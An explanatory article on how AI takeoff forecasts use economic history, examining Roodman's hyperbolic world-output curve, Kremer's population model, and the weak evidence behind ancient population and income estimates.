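# Economic history disputes and AI takeoff forecasts

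## Why do AI takeoff forecasts use economic history?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having a limited economic effect to transforming the economy. Forecasters disagree about how long it will last and how large the change will be. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes scenarios ranging from 0.12 per cent of extra output a year to growth of 30 per cent a year or more. A good deal of the argument concerns earlier events, such as the spread of farming, the Industrial Revolution and the electrification of factories.

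AI takeoff forecasts use economic history partly because economic output has a long record that forecasters can search for precedents, while the share of cognitive tasks that machines could do has no adequate record. Tom Davidson's takeoff model, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in 2023, measures takeoff by what AI can do. It counts the years between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could automate all of them, with a median estimate of about three years. Davidson also considers measuring takeoff by output, for instance by counting the years in which growth climbs from 5 to 30 per cent. That is easier to measure, but AI could improve explosively while bottlenecks hold back its effect on output.

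### Growth rates and doubling times

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world produces in a year. It equals population multiplied by average income (Davidson 2021, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*), and economists calculate it that way for the distant past. The series in Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living at subsistence level on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total, in 1990 prices. By 2019 the total was about $74 trillion.

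The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year, and the doubling time is how long output takes to double at that rate. The International Monetary Fund expects world growth of 3.1 per cent for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At that pace, output doubles in about 23 years. Davidson defines explosive growth as growth in gross world product (GWP) above 30 per cent a year, about ten times the recent rate, at which output would double every two to three years. Davidson notes that Britain and the United States took from about 1880 to 1950 to electrify. At ten times the pace, they would have needed seven years.

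These are growth rates for total output, so they include population growth. Economists who study rich countries usually quote growth in income per person, which excludes it, and comparing the two causes a lot of confusion.

Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that growth in labour, capital and land does not explain. If output rises by 3 per cent and extra workers, machines and land account for 2 percentage points of that, TFP has grown by 1 per cent. Economists find that sustained growth over long periods depends mainly on getting more value from the same or fewer inputs. *AI and the Economy* (2026) uses this finding as its starting point for thinking about AI. Because TFP is calculated as a remainder, any error in measuring the inputs affects it, so historians who agree on how much a country produced can still disagree about its TFP.

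### Two per cent a year

American income per person has grown at a steady rate of about 2 per cent a year since 1870, which compounds to a nineteenfold rise over 150 years. The economist Charles Jones emphasises this steadiness in his essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the passage in which he lists electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet, and observes that none of them seems to have changed the long-run rate. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the growth rate has stayed about the same.

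Someone who knew only that record would forecast continued growth of 2 per cent a year, and economists more or less do. Davidson's longer study, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), describes a survey in which every expert thought it 90 per cent likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5 per cent a year up to 2100. The organisers had given the experts growth figures for 1900 to 2000 but not the longer record. Davidson suspects that seeing it might have raised their odds of explosive growth. That may be true, but economists already know that growth was once much slower.

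A case for growth of 30 per cent needs either a precedent or a theory. The theory comes from standard growth models, many of which produce explosive growth if AI can replace human workers across nearly all jobs. But that condition has never held, and economists cannot use recent data to test what would happen if it did. Even the theorists therefore turn to history, to see whether growth has ever sped up on this scale and whether it did so for the reason the theory gives.

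World output grew by roughly 0.03 per cent a year in the distant past, later by 0.3 per cent, and in modern times by 3 per cent. This record seems to support forecasts of explosive growth in one respect, since it shows that the growth rate has risen greatly before. But it contains no precedent for the explosive rate of 30 per cent a year, which is ten times the modern rate.

A forecaster who uses historical records has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases treated as similar to the one at hand. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people forecast better when they add the record of similar cases (an "outside view") to their knowledge of the particular case (an "inside view"). Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), applies their advice to the whole world economy. That advice leaves open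 which cases count as similar. A forecaster who uses the United States since 1870 would predict growth of 2 per cent a year, while one who uses the world since the first farmers would predict accelerating growth. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* gives the example of a forecaster in 1800 who extrapolates from the eighteenth century and badly underestimates growth in the nineteenth.

Davidson puts more weight on the recent record when forecasting the near future, because its data are newer and better, and more on the long record for later dates. This is reasonable, but it gives little help with the 2040s, which fall between the two.

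### A curve, a mechanism or a delay

Forecasters take different things from the past, and it pays to keep them apart, because historians can damage one and leave the others standing.

The simplest way to use economic history in a takeoff forecast is to extrapolate past growth. Annual world economic growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 per cent. If the pattern continues, the next tenfold rise, to 30 per cent, will come within a few decades. This method doesn't require knowing why growth sped up, but it assumes that the pattern will hold. Roodman's statistical version, which uses 12,000 years of output data, gives a median date of 2047 for output becoming infinite.

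Infinite output follows from hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Under exponential growth, the growth rate stays constant and every doubling takes equally long. Both curves in the table start with an economy that doubles in 20 years.

| Size of economy (start = 1) | Exponential: length of this doubling | Exponential: years since start | Hyperbolic: length of this doubling | Hyperbolic: years since start |
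|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 years | 20 | 20 years | 20 |
| 4 | 20 years | 40 | 10 years | 30 |
| 8 | 20 years | 60 | 5 years | 35 |
| 16 | 20 years | 80 | 2.5 years | 37.5 |
| 32 | 20 years | 100 | 1.25 years | 38.75 |
| 64 | 20 years | 120 | 7.5 months | 39.4 |

In the table, the growth rate doubles whenever the economy does, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The last column never reaches 40, however many rows one adds, because the economy doubles infinitely many times before then. Roodman's estimate implies slower acceleration, with each doubling taking about two-thirds as long as the one before. From the same start, the economy would become infinite after about 63 years.

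No real economy can grow to infinite size by a fixed date, as a hyperbolic curve implies. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues illustrated this in 1960, apparently with tongue in cheek, when they fitted such a curve to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. A sensible reading of a hyperbolic curve is that growth keeps speeding up until something the curve leaves out stops it, but the curve can't be used to predict when that will happen.

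A forecaster can also borrow a mechanism that made growth speed up in the past. Davidson's example is a loop between ideas and people. Suppose that every hundred new ideas, such as a better plough or a cleaner well, allow the population to double. A small population might take 3,000 years to find the first hundred, the larger population might find the next hundred in 1,000 years, and the one after that in 300. Population here is an accumulable input, meaning an input to production that grows when output grows. Around 1880 the loop broke in the richer countries because families had fewer children as they became wealthier, and extra output went into higher incomes instead of more people. Growth then stopped accelerating, as the theory implies. AI could restore the loop, since extra output can buy more computers, which can run more AI workers, which can find more ideas.

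This argument can hold even if the ancient figures are quite inaccurate, but not if something other than the loop made growth speed up. Davidson concedes that most papers on very long-run growth instead credit a one-off change in production methods around the time of the Industrial Revolution, and that this explanation gives less reason to expect AI to speed growth up again. Davidson still thinks the loop played an important part.

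Forecasters also use economic history to estimate how long AI will take to affect the economy. Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric lighting in the 1870s, and according to Jones, electrification took about fifty years to transform factories and cities. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, meaning one used across most of the economy. The time between such a technology's first commercial use and its visible effect on national productivity is called its diffusion lag. Someone who dates the commercial start of modern AI to the early 2020s and assumes the same fifty-year lag would expect the transformation in the 2070s. This use of history usually leads to slower takeoff forecasts, whereas the curve and the loop lead to faster ones. It also needs much less historical data, only a starting date, an end date and decent productivity statistics for the years in between.

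### When a dispute matters

Historians disagree about nearly all of this, but many of their disagreements don't matter to forecasters. A dispute matters to a forecast only if switching from one side's figures to the other's noticeably changes the forecast. The size of that change is the forecast's sensitivity to the dispute.

There is no exact threshold for a noticeable change in a forecast, but the forecast's own uncertainty gives a rough scale. Roodman's 2047 forecast has a margin of 16 years either way, so a new population estimate that shifted it to 2050 would hardly count. An estimate that changed the hyperbolic curve to an exponential would leave the forecast without a date.

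Some AI takeoff forecasts do not use historical figures for economic output, so revisions to those figures cannot change their results. For example, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates the performance of AI systems on coding tasks and then estimates how much AI will speed up AI research.

At the other extreme, *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) presents a climate-economy model with one scenario in which AI sets off a new industrial revolution. Direct evidence on AI's productivity effect is scarce, so the model bases the size of that effect on past industrial revolutions. It estimates that the second, from about 1870 to 1914, raised annual growth from 0.54 to 1.20 per cent, a factor of 2.24, and that the digital one after 1970 raised it from 1.20 to 2.50 per cent. Any revision to these growth rates changes the factors directly. If growth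 before 1870 had been 0.8 per cent, the first factor would be 1.5. The digital doubling is also hard to reconcile with Jones, who sees no change in the American growth rate over the same decades. The model uses Angus Maddison's historical database, while Jones uses American income per person, which may account for much of the gap. A forecaster who used Jones's series would have almost no speed-up to put into the model.

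Whether a definition of takeoff has historical precedents can also depend on estimates of past output. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one, and likewise for eight years and two, and so on. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) examines whether the world economy has ever broken that pattern, which would be a precedent for a fast takeoff. It found one clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BCE, when output doubled in 1,000 years after never having doubled within 4,000, and one probable earlier case, around the beginning of agriculture. Both cases are prehistoric. If the true figure for 4000 BCE were much higher than the estimate, the clear case would disappear.

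The dispute that has drawn the most attention among AI forecasters is harder to judge. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) found very little support for the idea that growth was hyperbolic before the Industrial Revolution, and concluded that there is less reason to expect a future growth explosion than people had supposed. In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky considered what would follow if Garfinkel were right. Karnofsky had used the accelerating curve to argue that this century may be the most important in history. The natural alternative to that curve is a series of growth modes, long periods of roughly constant exponential growth that each end with a jump to a faster one. The economist Robin Hanson had extrapolated such a series in 2000 and arrived at a possible new mode within a century, with output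 doubling every two weeks or less. Karnofsky therefore still considered his conclusions "about right", with somewhat weaker support.

How reassuring that is depends on Hanson's extrapolation from a handful of past jumps. Karnofsky admits there is no strong reason to think the next jump will resemble them.

Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, accepted that the population figures for the years 1 to 1500 are mostly noise. He said that dropping them had little net effect on his view of whether growth had accelerated continuously or in jumps. He already thought continuous acceleration was the simpler hypothesis, and the better data after 1500 seemed to him to show it. Garfinkel had started from the ancient figures, so his view depended on them more.

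## What does a curve fitted to 12,000 years of output predict?

The curve predicts infinite output in about 2047, give or take 16 years. David Roodman, who fitted it, does not expect that to happen, but people still cite the date in arguments about AI takeoff. The date depends mostly on the growth rate that the fitted equation gives for the world economy today, which is about twice the actual rate.

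### Von Foerster's population curve

Roodman's method descends from a 1960 paper in which Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot projected that world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. They used 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s. Biologists usually assume that a population's growth slows as it gets larger, because animals in a crowded habitat compete for food and attract predators. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate, so a larger group can cooperate better against nature and its growth rate might rise with its numbers.

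Their formula was

population = 179 billion ÷ (years left until late 2026)^0.99

Since the exponent is almost 1, the population doubles whenever the time left until the fitted date halves. The formula matched the estimates with a typical error of about 7 per cent. The fitted date was 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, plus or minus five and a half years. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, notes that the 1960 paper also discussed how people would keep their numbers in check.

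Here is how the formula compares with the population figures that Roodman uses.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 23.2 | 7.6 |

For thirty years world population stayed slightly ahead of the formula, and in 1987 Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. The formula failed in the 1990s, as Shendruk (2026) shows in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. By the end of 2025 it predicted a population doubling every six months. The actual population a month before the predicted doomsday was about 8.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

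Population growth fell below the formula's prediction before the population itself did. In 1980 the formula implied growth of 2.1 per cent a year and the real rate was 1.8 per cent, yet the population stayed above the curve for another decade or more. A series can follow a hyperbola closely for years after the rule behind it has stopped working, so tests of such a curve should compare growth rates as well as levels. Roodman's curve does much worse on growth rates than its close fit suggests.

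### Kremer's mechanism

Von Foerster's team offered cooperation as a loose explanation. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer turned the idea into a model and extended the data back to one million BCE.

The model is a version of the loop between ideas and people. Output depends on technology, labour and a fixed amount of land, so extra people lower income per head. Population grows until income falls to the level at which families just replace themselves. Technology therefore sets the size of the population. If land earns about a third of output, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people.

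Kremer then assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population. Everyone can use an idea once someone has found it, so twice as many people means technology improves twice as fast. Combining the two steps gives

population growth rate = 3 × (inventiveness per person) × population

so the growth rate is proportional to the population. Kremer's figures broadly agree until the 1960s. Between the year 1 and 1960 world population rose about eighteenfold, from 170 million to 3 billion, while its growth rate rose about 36-fold, from 0.056 to 2 per cent a year. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another, and found that those with more people at the start went on to have faster growth in both technology and population.

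The strength of the effect depends on how inventions add up. If each invention improves technology by a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, the growth rate rises with population to the power of about two-thirds. That is still enough for a finite-time explosion, but Kremer did not forecast one. He acknowledges that population growth had levelled off, and in his fuller model families have fewer children as they get richer, which eventually slows population growth.

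### The growth equation

Roodman applied the same kind of equation to GWP, on the grounds that output measures a society's capacity to innovate better than headcount does. In its simplest form the equation is

growth rate = s × y^B

where y is GWP in billions of 1990 dollars. B says how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy, and s is a constant that sets the overall pace. Growth is exponential if B is zero and hyperbolic if B is above zero. For the period since 10,000 BCE Roodman's preferred estimates are 0.552 for B and 0.000147 for s. Growth then rises by about 47 per cent each time the economy doubles, and it takes a 3.5-fold increase in GWP to double the growth rate.

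A short derivation gives the date at which output becomes infinite. Call the growth rate g. When GWP rises by 1 per cent, g rises by B per cent of itself, so g grows at the rate B × g. In absolute terms it increases by B × g² a year. The quantity 1/g is easier to follow, because it falls by exactly B every year:

d(1/g)/dt = −(1/g²) × dg/dt = −(1/g²) × B × g² = −B

When 1/g reaches zero, growth is infinite. If it starts at 1/g₀, where g₀ is the growth rate today, it gets there after

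T = 1 / (B × g₀)

years. An economy growing at 4 per cent, for example, has 1/g equal to 25. Take away 0.552 each year and it reaches zero after about 45 years.

The formula contains only B and today's growth rate, so the 12,000 years of history affect the predicted date only through those two numbers.

### Adding randomness

Real economies do not follow smooth curves, because plagues and wars push output down and lucky inventions can push it up. Most earlier researchers drew the best curve through the data and treated the gaps between curve and data as errors. But a shock to a hyperbolic economy doesn't fade. If someone invents the wheel a thousand years early, the economy is larger from then on, so it also grows faster. Kremer modeled each observation as depending on the previous one, but he added the random part only at the end of each interval, which ignored how a shock early in the interval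 would change growth later in it.

Roodman borrowed a tool from finance, where analysts use it to model share prices. It treats time as continuous and gives the economy a random nudge at every instant. The full equation is

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The first bracket contains the growth equation from above plus δ, a constant drag for losses such as forgotten skills. In Roodman's preferred fit, δ is only about 0.003 per cent a year. The last term adds randomness, where W is a random walk and σ sets the size of its steps. Roodman chose this form for the random term partly because it gives exact formulas for the probability of any future level of GWP, but he warns that it is inflexible and may give a wrong estimate of how random history has been.

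Roodman used those formulas to search for the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the observed history most probable, taking each observation as the starting point for the next. The oldest observations are rough, so they count about a third as much as modern ones. Roodman tested the method by trying to recover B from artificial histories in which its true value was 0.552. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, against 0.136 for the method Kremer used. This test shows only that the new method works when the model is right.

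The simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE vary widely. The median one explodes in 1527, but in a sample of twenty, one takes off by 3000 BCE and others have not done so by 5000 CE. When the simulations start from the actual GWP of 2019, the median explosion comes in 2047. The probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output merely possible.

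The margin of 16 years is a 95 per cent range for the median date. It reflects uncertainty in the equation's fitted parameters but not the possibility that the equation itself is wrong, which is a much bigger source of doubt.

### What sets the date

For 2019 output of $73.6 trillion, the growth equation gives 0.000147 × 73,640^0.552, or about 7 per cent a year. In Roodman's data, the world economy had grown by about 3.6 per cent a year since 2010, and the equation gives 6 per cent at the 2010 level of output. At the 1960 level it gives 2.2 per cent, but actual growth over the following decade was 5 per cent. The equation derives growth from the size of the economy alone and does not use the recent growth rate.

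This matters a great deal because today's growth rate is one of the two numbers in the formula for T. The table keeps B at 0.552 and changes only the starting rate. The last column shows Davidson's results from simulating Roodman's model with and without such a correction.

| Growth in 2020 | Years until output is infinite (T) | Date | Davidson's median for the first year of 30 per cent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
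| 7 per cent (the fitted equation) | 26 | 2046 | 2043 |
| 3.5 per cent (average world growth over the previous 20 years) | 52 | 2072 | about 2075 |
| 2 per cent (recent growth in the richest economies) | 91 | 2111 | 2110 or later |

In the bare equation, growth passes 30 per cent about six years before output becomes infinite, so Davidson's simulated dates are three to nine years later than those from the simple arithmetic, though they follow the same pattern. Davidson tried two rough ways of forcing growth in 2020 down to 2 per cent. Slowing the model's growth by the same factor at every step gave 2110. The other method gave dates from 2120 to 2140, depending on an arbitrary choice of timescale.

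The delay is so long because a hyperbolic growth rate rises most slowly at the start. Going from 2 to 7 per cent takes 65 of the 91 years, and going from 7 per cent to infinity takes only 26. Davidson measures the rise in doublings of the growth rate, with 1.8 doublings from 2 to 7 per cent and another 1.8 from 7 to 24 per cent. Roodman's equation treats the first, slower half of that rise as already over.

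Which starting rate to use is debatable. The 2 per cent figure describes countries at the technological frontier, while the world rate also includes countries that are catching up, which can't continue indefinitely. With the 3.1 per cent world growth that the International Monetary Fund expects for 2026, the formula gives 58 years, or about 2084. Davidson gives the corrected models more weight than the original, while acknowledging that they will overcorrect if recent decades happen to be unusually slow. That seems right, at least for the next few decades, because the current growth rate is among the best-measured numbers in the series, and a forecast that gets it wrong by a factor of two has a poor starting point.

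The choice of B matters less than the starting growth rate. Roodman fitted the equation to four versions of the data, and his estimates of B run from 0.43 to 0.63. If growth starts at 3.5 per cent in 2020, that range puts the date between 2065 and 2087. Lowering the starting rate from 7 to 2 per cent delays it by 65 years.

The four fits also show how much of the variation in Roodman's own dates comes from the implied current growth rate. The third column below comes from putting 2019 output into each fitted equation.

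| Data used | B | Implied growth in 2019 | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, one observation per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 8.5 per cent | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BCE, one observation per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 7.1 per cent | 2047 |
| From 1 million BCE, annual observations after 1950 | 0.52 | 4.9 per cent | 2060 |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual observations after 1950 | 0.43 | 4.4 per cent | 2073 |

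Switching from decade-by-decade to annual data after 1950 delays the predicted explosion by 19 or 26 years, whereas dropping almost a million years of prehistory delays it by only 6 or 13. Roodman mildly prefers the decade data because annual figures include short-term swings that cancel out and could bias B downwards. The two annual versions fail both statistical tests of fit, and the two decade versions pass one, perhaps only because they have fewer observations. So a forecaster could reasonably pick 2073 over 2047 while accepting Roodman's framework and all the ancient figures.

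The predicted date has also moved later as new data came in. When Roodman ended his preferred series in 2000, the median explosion year was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data moved it to 2047. The essay *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* finds the same slippage over the last few decades. Population forecasts have shifted too. Von Foerster's team predicted that population would reach infinity in 2026, while Roodman's method, applied to population data up to 2019, gives 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. Some of that shift comes from the change of method, but most of it is probably due to the slowdown in population growth since the 1960s.

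### What Roodman takes from the curve

Roodman reads the infinity as the point where the equation stops describing the world, much as the equations of classical physics fail near the speed of light. For example, the equation leaves out delay. It treats innovation as a stream of infinitely many tiny steps that spread around the world instantly, but real inventions take years to adopt. Roodman illustrates the difference with a simplified economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. Reinvestment is four times larger in the next generation, so each input grows from 2 to 6, and output becomes 6 × 6 = 36. A generation later it is 1,764. Growth speeds up sharply,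 but output never becomes infinite because the economy moves in steps of finite length.

The equation also leaves out natural resources. In one simulation, Roodman added a stock of resources that renews slowly and that production depletes. Output took off, ran the resources down and then collapsed to zero. Roodman hopes this is unrealistic, since people would presumably change their behaviour along the way, a response the equation also omits. The simulation shows that a model can produce accelerating growth for thousands of years without output becoming infinite.

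Roodman concludes that if the long-run pattern continues, there will be another economic explosion of some kind, large but finite, and that AI is the most plausible cause. Roodman also concludes that the world economy is less stable than standard growth theory suggests, and could swing sharply up or down. This second conclusion rests on theory as well as data, because Roodman argues that acceleration follows easily from economic theory while constant growth has to be assumed. In the example above, growth accelerates because output feeds back into every input, including technology. Robert Solow's classic growth model produces steady growth because it assumes that technology and labour grow at fixed rates that don't depend on output.

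Davidson started out with much the same view and later gave it up. Semi-endogenous growth, a theory in which ideas get harder to find and steady growth needs ever more researchers, can account for both the early acceleration and the steady growth since 1900. It differs from Roodman's model mainly in not assuming that more output leads to more people, an assumption that no longer holds in richer countries. By default, Davidson trusts the semi-endogenous forecasts, which show growth slowing gradually if population levels off. If Davidson is right, the instability Roodman describes applies to a world in which more output still leads to more people.

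That objection counts even more against using the curve to date AI. *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* does so anyway, as a curiosity. On Roodman's median path, world output doubles between roughly 2037 and 2040. AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra defines transformative AI as software that could make the world economy double within four years, so the essay dates it to about 2037, with perhaps a 20 per cent chance by 2030. It advises against relying on either figure and suggests a later median with a wider spread.

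Davidson thinks the exercise is unreliable for a more basic reason. Roodman's equation assumes that extra output already produces extra minds to find new ideas. At present it mostly doesn't, though advanced AI might restore this feedback loop. The curve may give some indication of how quickly growth could rise once that happens, but it can't be used to predict when, because the equation assumes the loop already exists.

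## How reliable are the estimates for ancient population and output?

Roodman's curve needs a figure for world output in 10,000 BCE, when nobody counted people or recorded prices. Most of the population guesses behind such figures go back to a single book, and researchers usually assume that everyone's income was at subsistence level. The resulting estimates are good enough to show that growth is far faster now than in the Stone Age, but not whether it was already speeding up between the start of farming and about 1500.

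### Four million people by way of gorillas

McEvedy and Jones (1978), in *Atlas of World Population History*, started their estimate of early human population from the density of gorillas, about one per square kilometre. Early humans ate meat, and land supports far fewer meat-eaters than plant-eaters because most of the energy is lost at each step of the food chain. McEvedy and Jones therefore assumed one early human per ten square kilometres, about the density at which Aboriginal Australians had lived in modern times. They put the range of *Homo erectus* at 68 million square kilometres and assumed that a quarter of it was habitable, which gives 1.7 million people. Modern humans later spread into the far north, the Americas and Australia, roughly doubling the territory, and the climate improved, so McEvedy and Jones estimated that the population had somewhat more than doubled by 10,000 BCE,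 to nearly 4 million.

This is a sensible way to get a rough number, but assuming that half the range was habitable, instead of a quarter, would have given an estimate of nearly 8 million. McEvedy and Jones say that their figures for the earliest periods are about orders of magnitude, and they cite other estimates for 10,000 BCE that range from 1 to 10 million.

They explain the next few thousand years more briefly, in one paragraph. Population grew, "according to us", by nearly 50 per cent in the fifth millennium BCE and by roughly 100 per cent in each of the next three. Around 1000 BCE the doubling time fell to 500 years, and the total passed 100 million in 500 BCE. Kremer's figures are the same growth rates written out as totals: 5 million people in 5000 BCE, then 7, 14, 27 and 50 million at intervals of a thousand years, and 100 million in 500 BCE. This is probably the paragraph Garfinkel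 means in the best-known complaint in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, that Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE come from a single speculative paragraph. Kremer describes the figures before 200 BCE as based on archaeological and anthropological evidence, which overstates the evidence for them. The later figures have a better foundation, since they add up regional estimates that draw on sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses.

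McEvedy and Jones were open about this. They explain that they left words like "about" and "maybe" out of their commentary because too many of them make tedious reading. They also insist that they haven't just pulled figures out of the sky, then add, "Well, not often." Other people copied the numbers without these caveats. Davidson, for example, writes that world growth first exceeded 0.03 per cent a year in 5000 BCE. That date is the start of the pattern in which growth rises tenfold and then tenfold again, and it matches the rise from 5 to 7 million people.

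### One book, many series

Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, compared the main series of estimates and traced their citations. Most of them lead back to the same source, so a forecaster who doubts one series may not get an independent check from a second.

HYDE 3.2, a 2017 database of historical population and land use, is essentially the atlas with United Nations figures for recent decades and some regional changes that Newberry could not identify. Angus Maddison, the economic historian whose income estimates most long-run series use, drew heavily on the atlas for the period before 1500. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (De Long, 1998) and *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999) both take their population figures from Kremer. Hanson then based his growth modes on De Long's series, so the hyperbolic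 curve and its main rival are fitted to largely the same guesses.

| Series | Where the ancient population figures come from |
|---|---|
| Kremer | McEvedy and Jones back to 10,000 BCE, and the ecologist Edward Deevey before that |
| De Long | Kremer |
| Jones | Kremer |
| Hanson | De Long |
| Maddison | Mostly McEvedy and Jones before 1500 |
| HYDE 3.2 | Mostly McEvedy and Jones |
| Roodman | The same 4 million for 10,000 BCE |

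According to Newberry, McEvedy and Jones's atlas relied on estimates from decades earlier, especially a 1948 study of medieval Britain, and many fairly recent series contain figures that are 40 to 100 years old. Newberry also suspects that worries about overpopulation, or the idea that some lands were empty before Europeans arrived, influenced twentieth-century estimates.

De Long said that it would not have mattered which authority he chose, because nearly all the long-run estimates were close together. He added that this did not mean they were correct, "just that they are the same."

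To avoid relying on one source, Kremer repeated his test on three other data sets, by Deevey, Colin Clark and John Durand, and found that population growth rose with population in all three. But Durand, a demographer, had graded Clark's estimates from A to D and gave most of them a D, meaning that Clark had assumed a rate of population growth instead of using evidence from the place and time. Assumed rates provide little evidence about how growth rates behave. Durand's own series gave Kremer only five data points. All three data sets also extend into modern times, when nobody disputes that growth sped up.

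### Income at subsistence

Income per person is harder to estimate than population, and the usual solution is to assume it stayed constant. Maddison's approach, as De Long describes it, sets average income before 1500 at about subsistence level. Roodman's estimate of $400 a year for 10,000 BCE follows the same approach. *The World Economy* (Maddison, 2001) estimates that average world income did not rise at all in the first thousand years CE and then rose thirteenfold in the second.

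If income per person never changes, output grows exactly as fast as population. The ancient part of such a GWP series is therefore the population series multiplied by 400 and provides no further evidence about growth.

De Long estimated early income per person from population growth instead of assuming it was constant. Between 1820 and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of world population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. De Long assumed that the link was causal, with better-fed populations growing faster, and applied it to earlier dates. Both factors in the output estimates, population and income per person, therefore come from population figures. The method also gives odd results. In the version without a special adjustment for new kinds of goods, average income in 1300 CE is $331, slightly less than the $340 for a million years earlier, even though people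 in 1300 had cities, ploughs and ships. The estimate for 1300 is low because population had stopped growing.

Errors in estimated income matter more in some periods than in others. Between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE the estimated population doubled more than five times, so even a large error in income changes the growth rate only a little. Between 1 and 1500 CE the population doubled only 1.3 times. If average income had risen by half in that period, output would have doubled about every 785 years instead of every 1,135, and the case for acceleration would look stronger. Assuming constant income may therefore make growth before 1500 look slower than it was.

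Newer work has improved the modern end of these series more than the ancient end. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2025) uses the 2023 version of the Maddison Project Database, in which Jutta Bolt and Jan Luiten van Zanden continue Maddison's work for 169 countries. Such revisions matter a good deal for comparing countries, but they don't improve the estimates for the millennia before 1 CE, which the database doesn't cover. Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run*, updated in July 2026, also begins in 1 CE and still takes some of its figures from Maddison's 2010 database. When Newberry combined the Maddison Project's regional figures into a world average, the result rose sharply around 1250 and then declined slowly until about 1700. Newberry attributed this pattern to gaps in the regional coverage and used De Long's series instead.

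### The population of the world in the year 1

Much of the evidence for acceleration before 1500 depends on the population estimate for 1 CE. Kremer gives populations of 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500. Population therefore took about 1,850 years to double before 1 CE and about 1,135 years afterward, which looks like acceleration. A higher figure for 1 CE would shorten the first doubling time and lengthen the second, weakening that evidence.

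| World population in 1 CE | Doubling time, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Doubling time, 1 to 1500 CE |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 1,850 years | 1,135 years |
| 231 million | 1,710 years | 1,710 years |
| 255 million | 1,670 years | 2,035 years |
| 300 million | 1,605 years | 2,980 years |

If the world had about 231 million people in 1 CE, 36 per cent more than Kremer's figure, its population grew at the same average rate from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE as from 1 CE to 1500. With a higher figure, growth slowed after 1 CE. The figure for 10,000 BCE matters much less. The threshold would be 193 million if there were only 1 million people then, and 261 million if there were 10 million.

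An error of that size is quite possible. HYDE gives an uncertainty of 75 per cent for 1 CE and 95 per cent for 10,000 BCE, and even these ranges rest partly on its compilers' judgement. The U.S. Census Bureau lists estimates for 1 CE from 170 million, in the atlas, to 400 million. The demographer Jean-Noël Biraben gives 255 million, 50 per cent more than Kremer's number, and the United Nations gave 300 million in 1999. Some of these sources also give higher populations for 1500, but that does not restore the acceleration. Biraben's 460 million implies a doubling time of about 1,760 years between 1 CE and 1500, and the United Nations' 500 million implies about 2,035.

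McEvedy and Jones knew that their estimate of 170 million people in 1 CE was unusually low. The five sources that Durand cited for that date average nearly 300 million, and 170 million falls outside the range he considered reasonable. They defended their figure mainly by their study of the Roman world, where they thought the case against higher numbers was very strong. That is a proper historical argument, and it may be right. Their other argument is a problem for anyone testing growth curves. They say 170 million fits better on the sort of rising curve that, in their view, everyone agrees best describes population growth. They also suspect that Deevey got his even lower figure, 133 million, by reading it off a graph in the same way.

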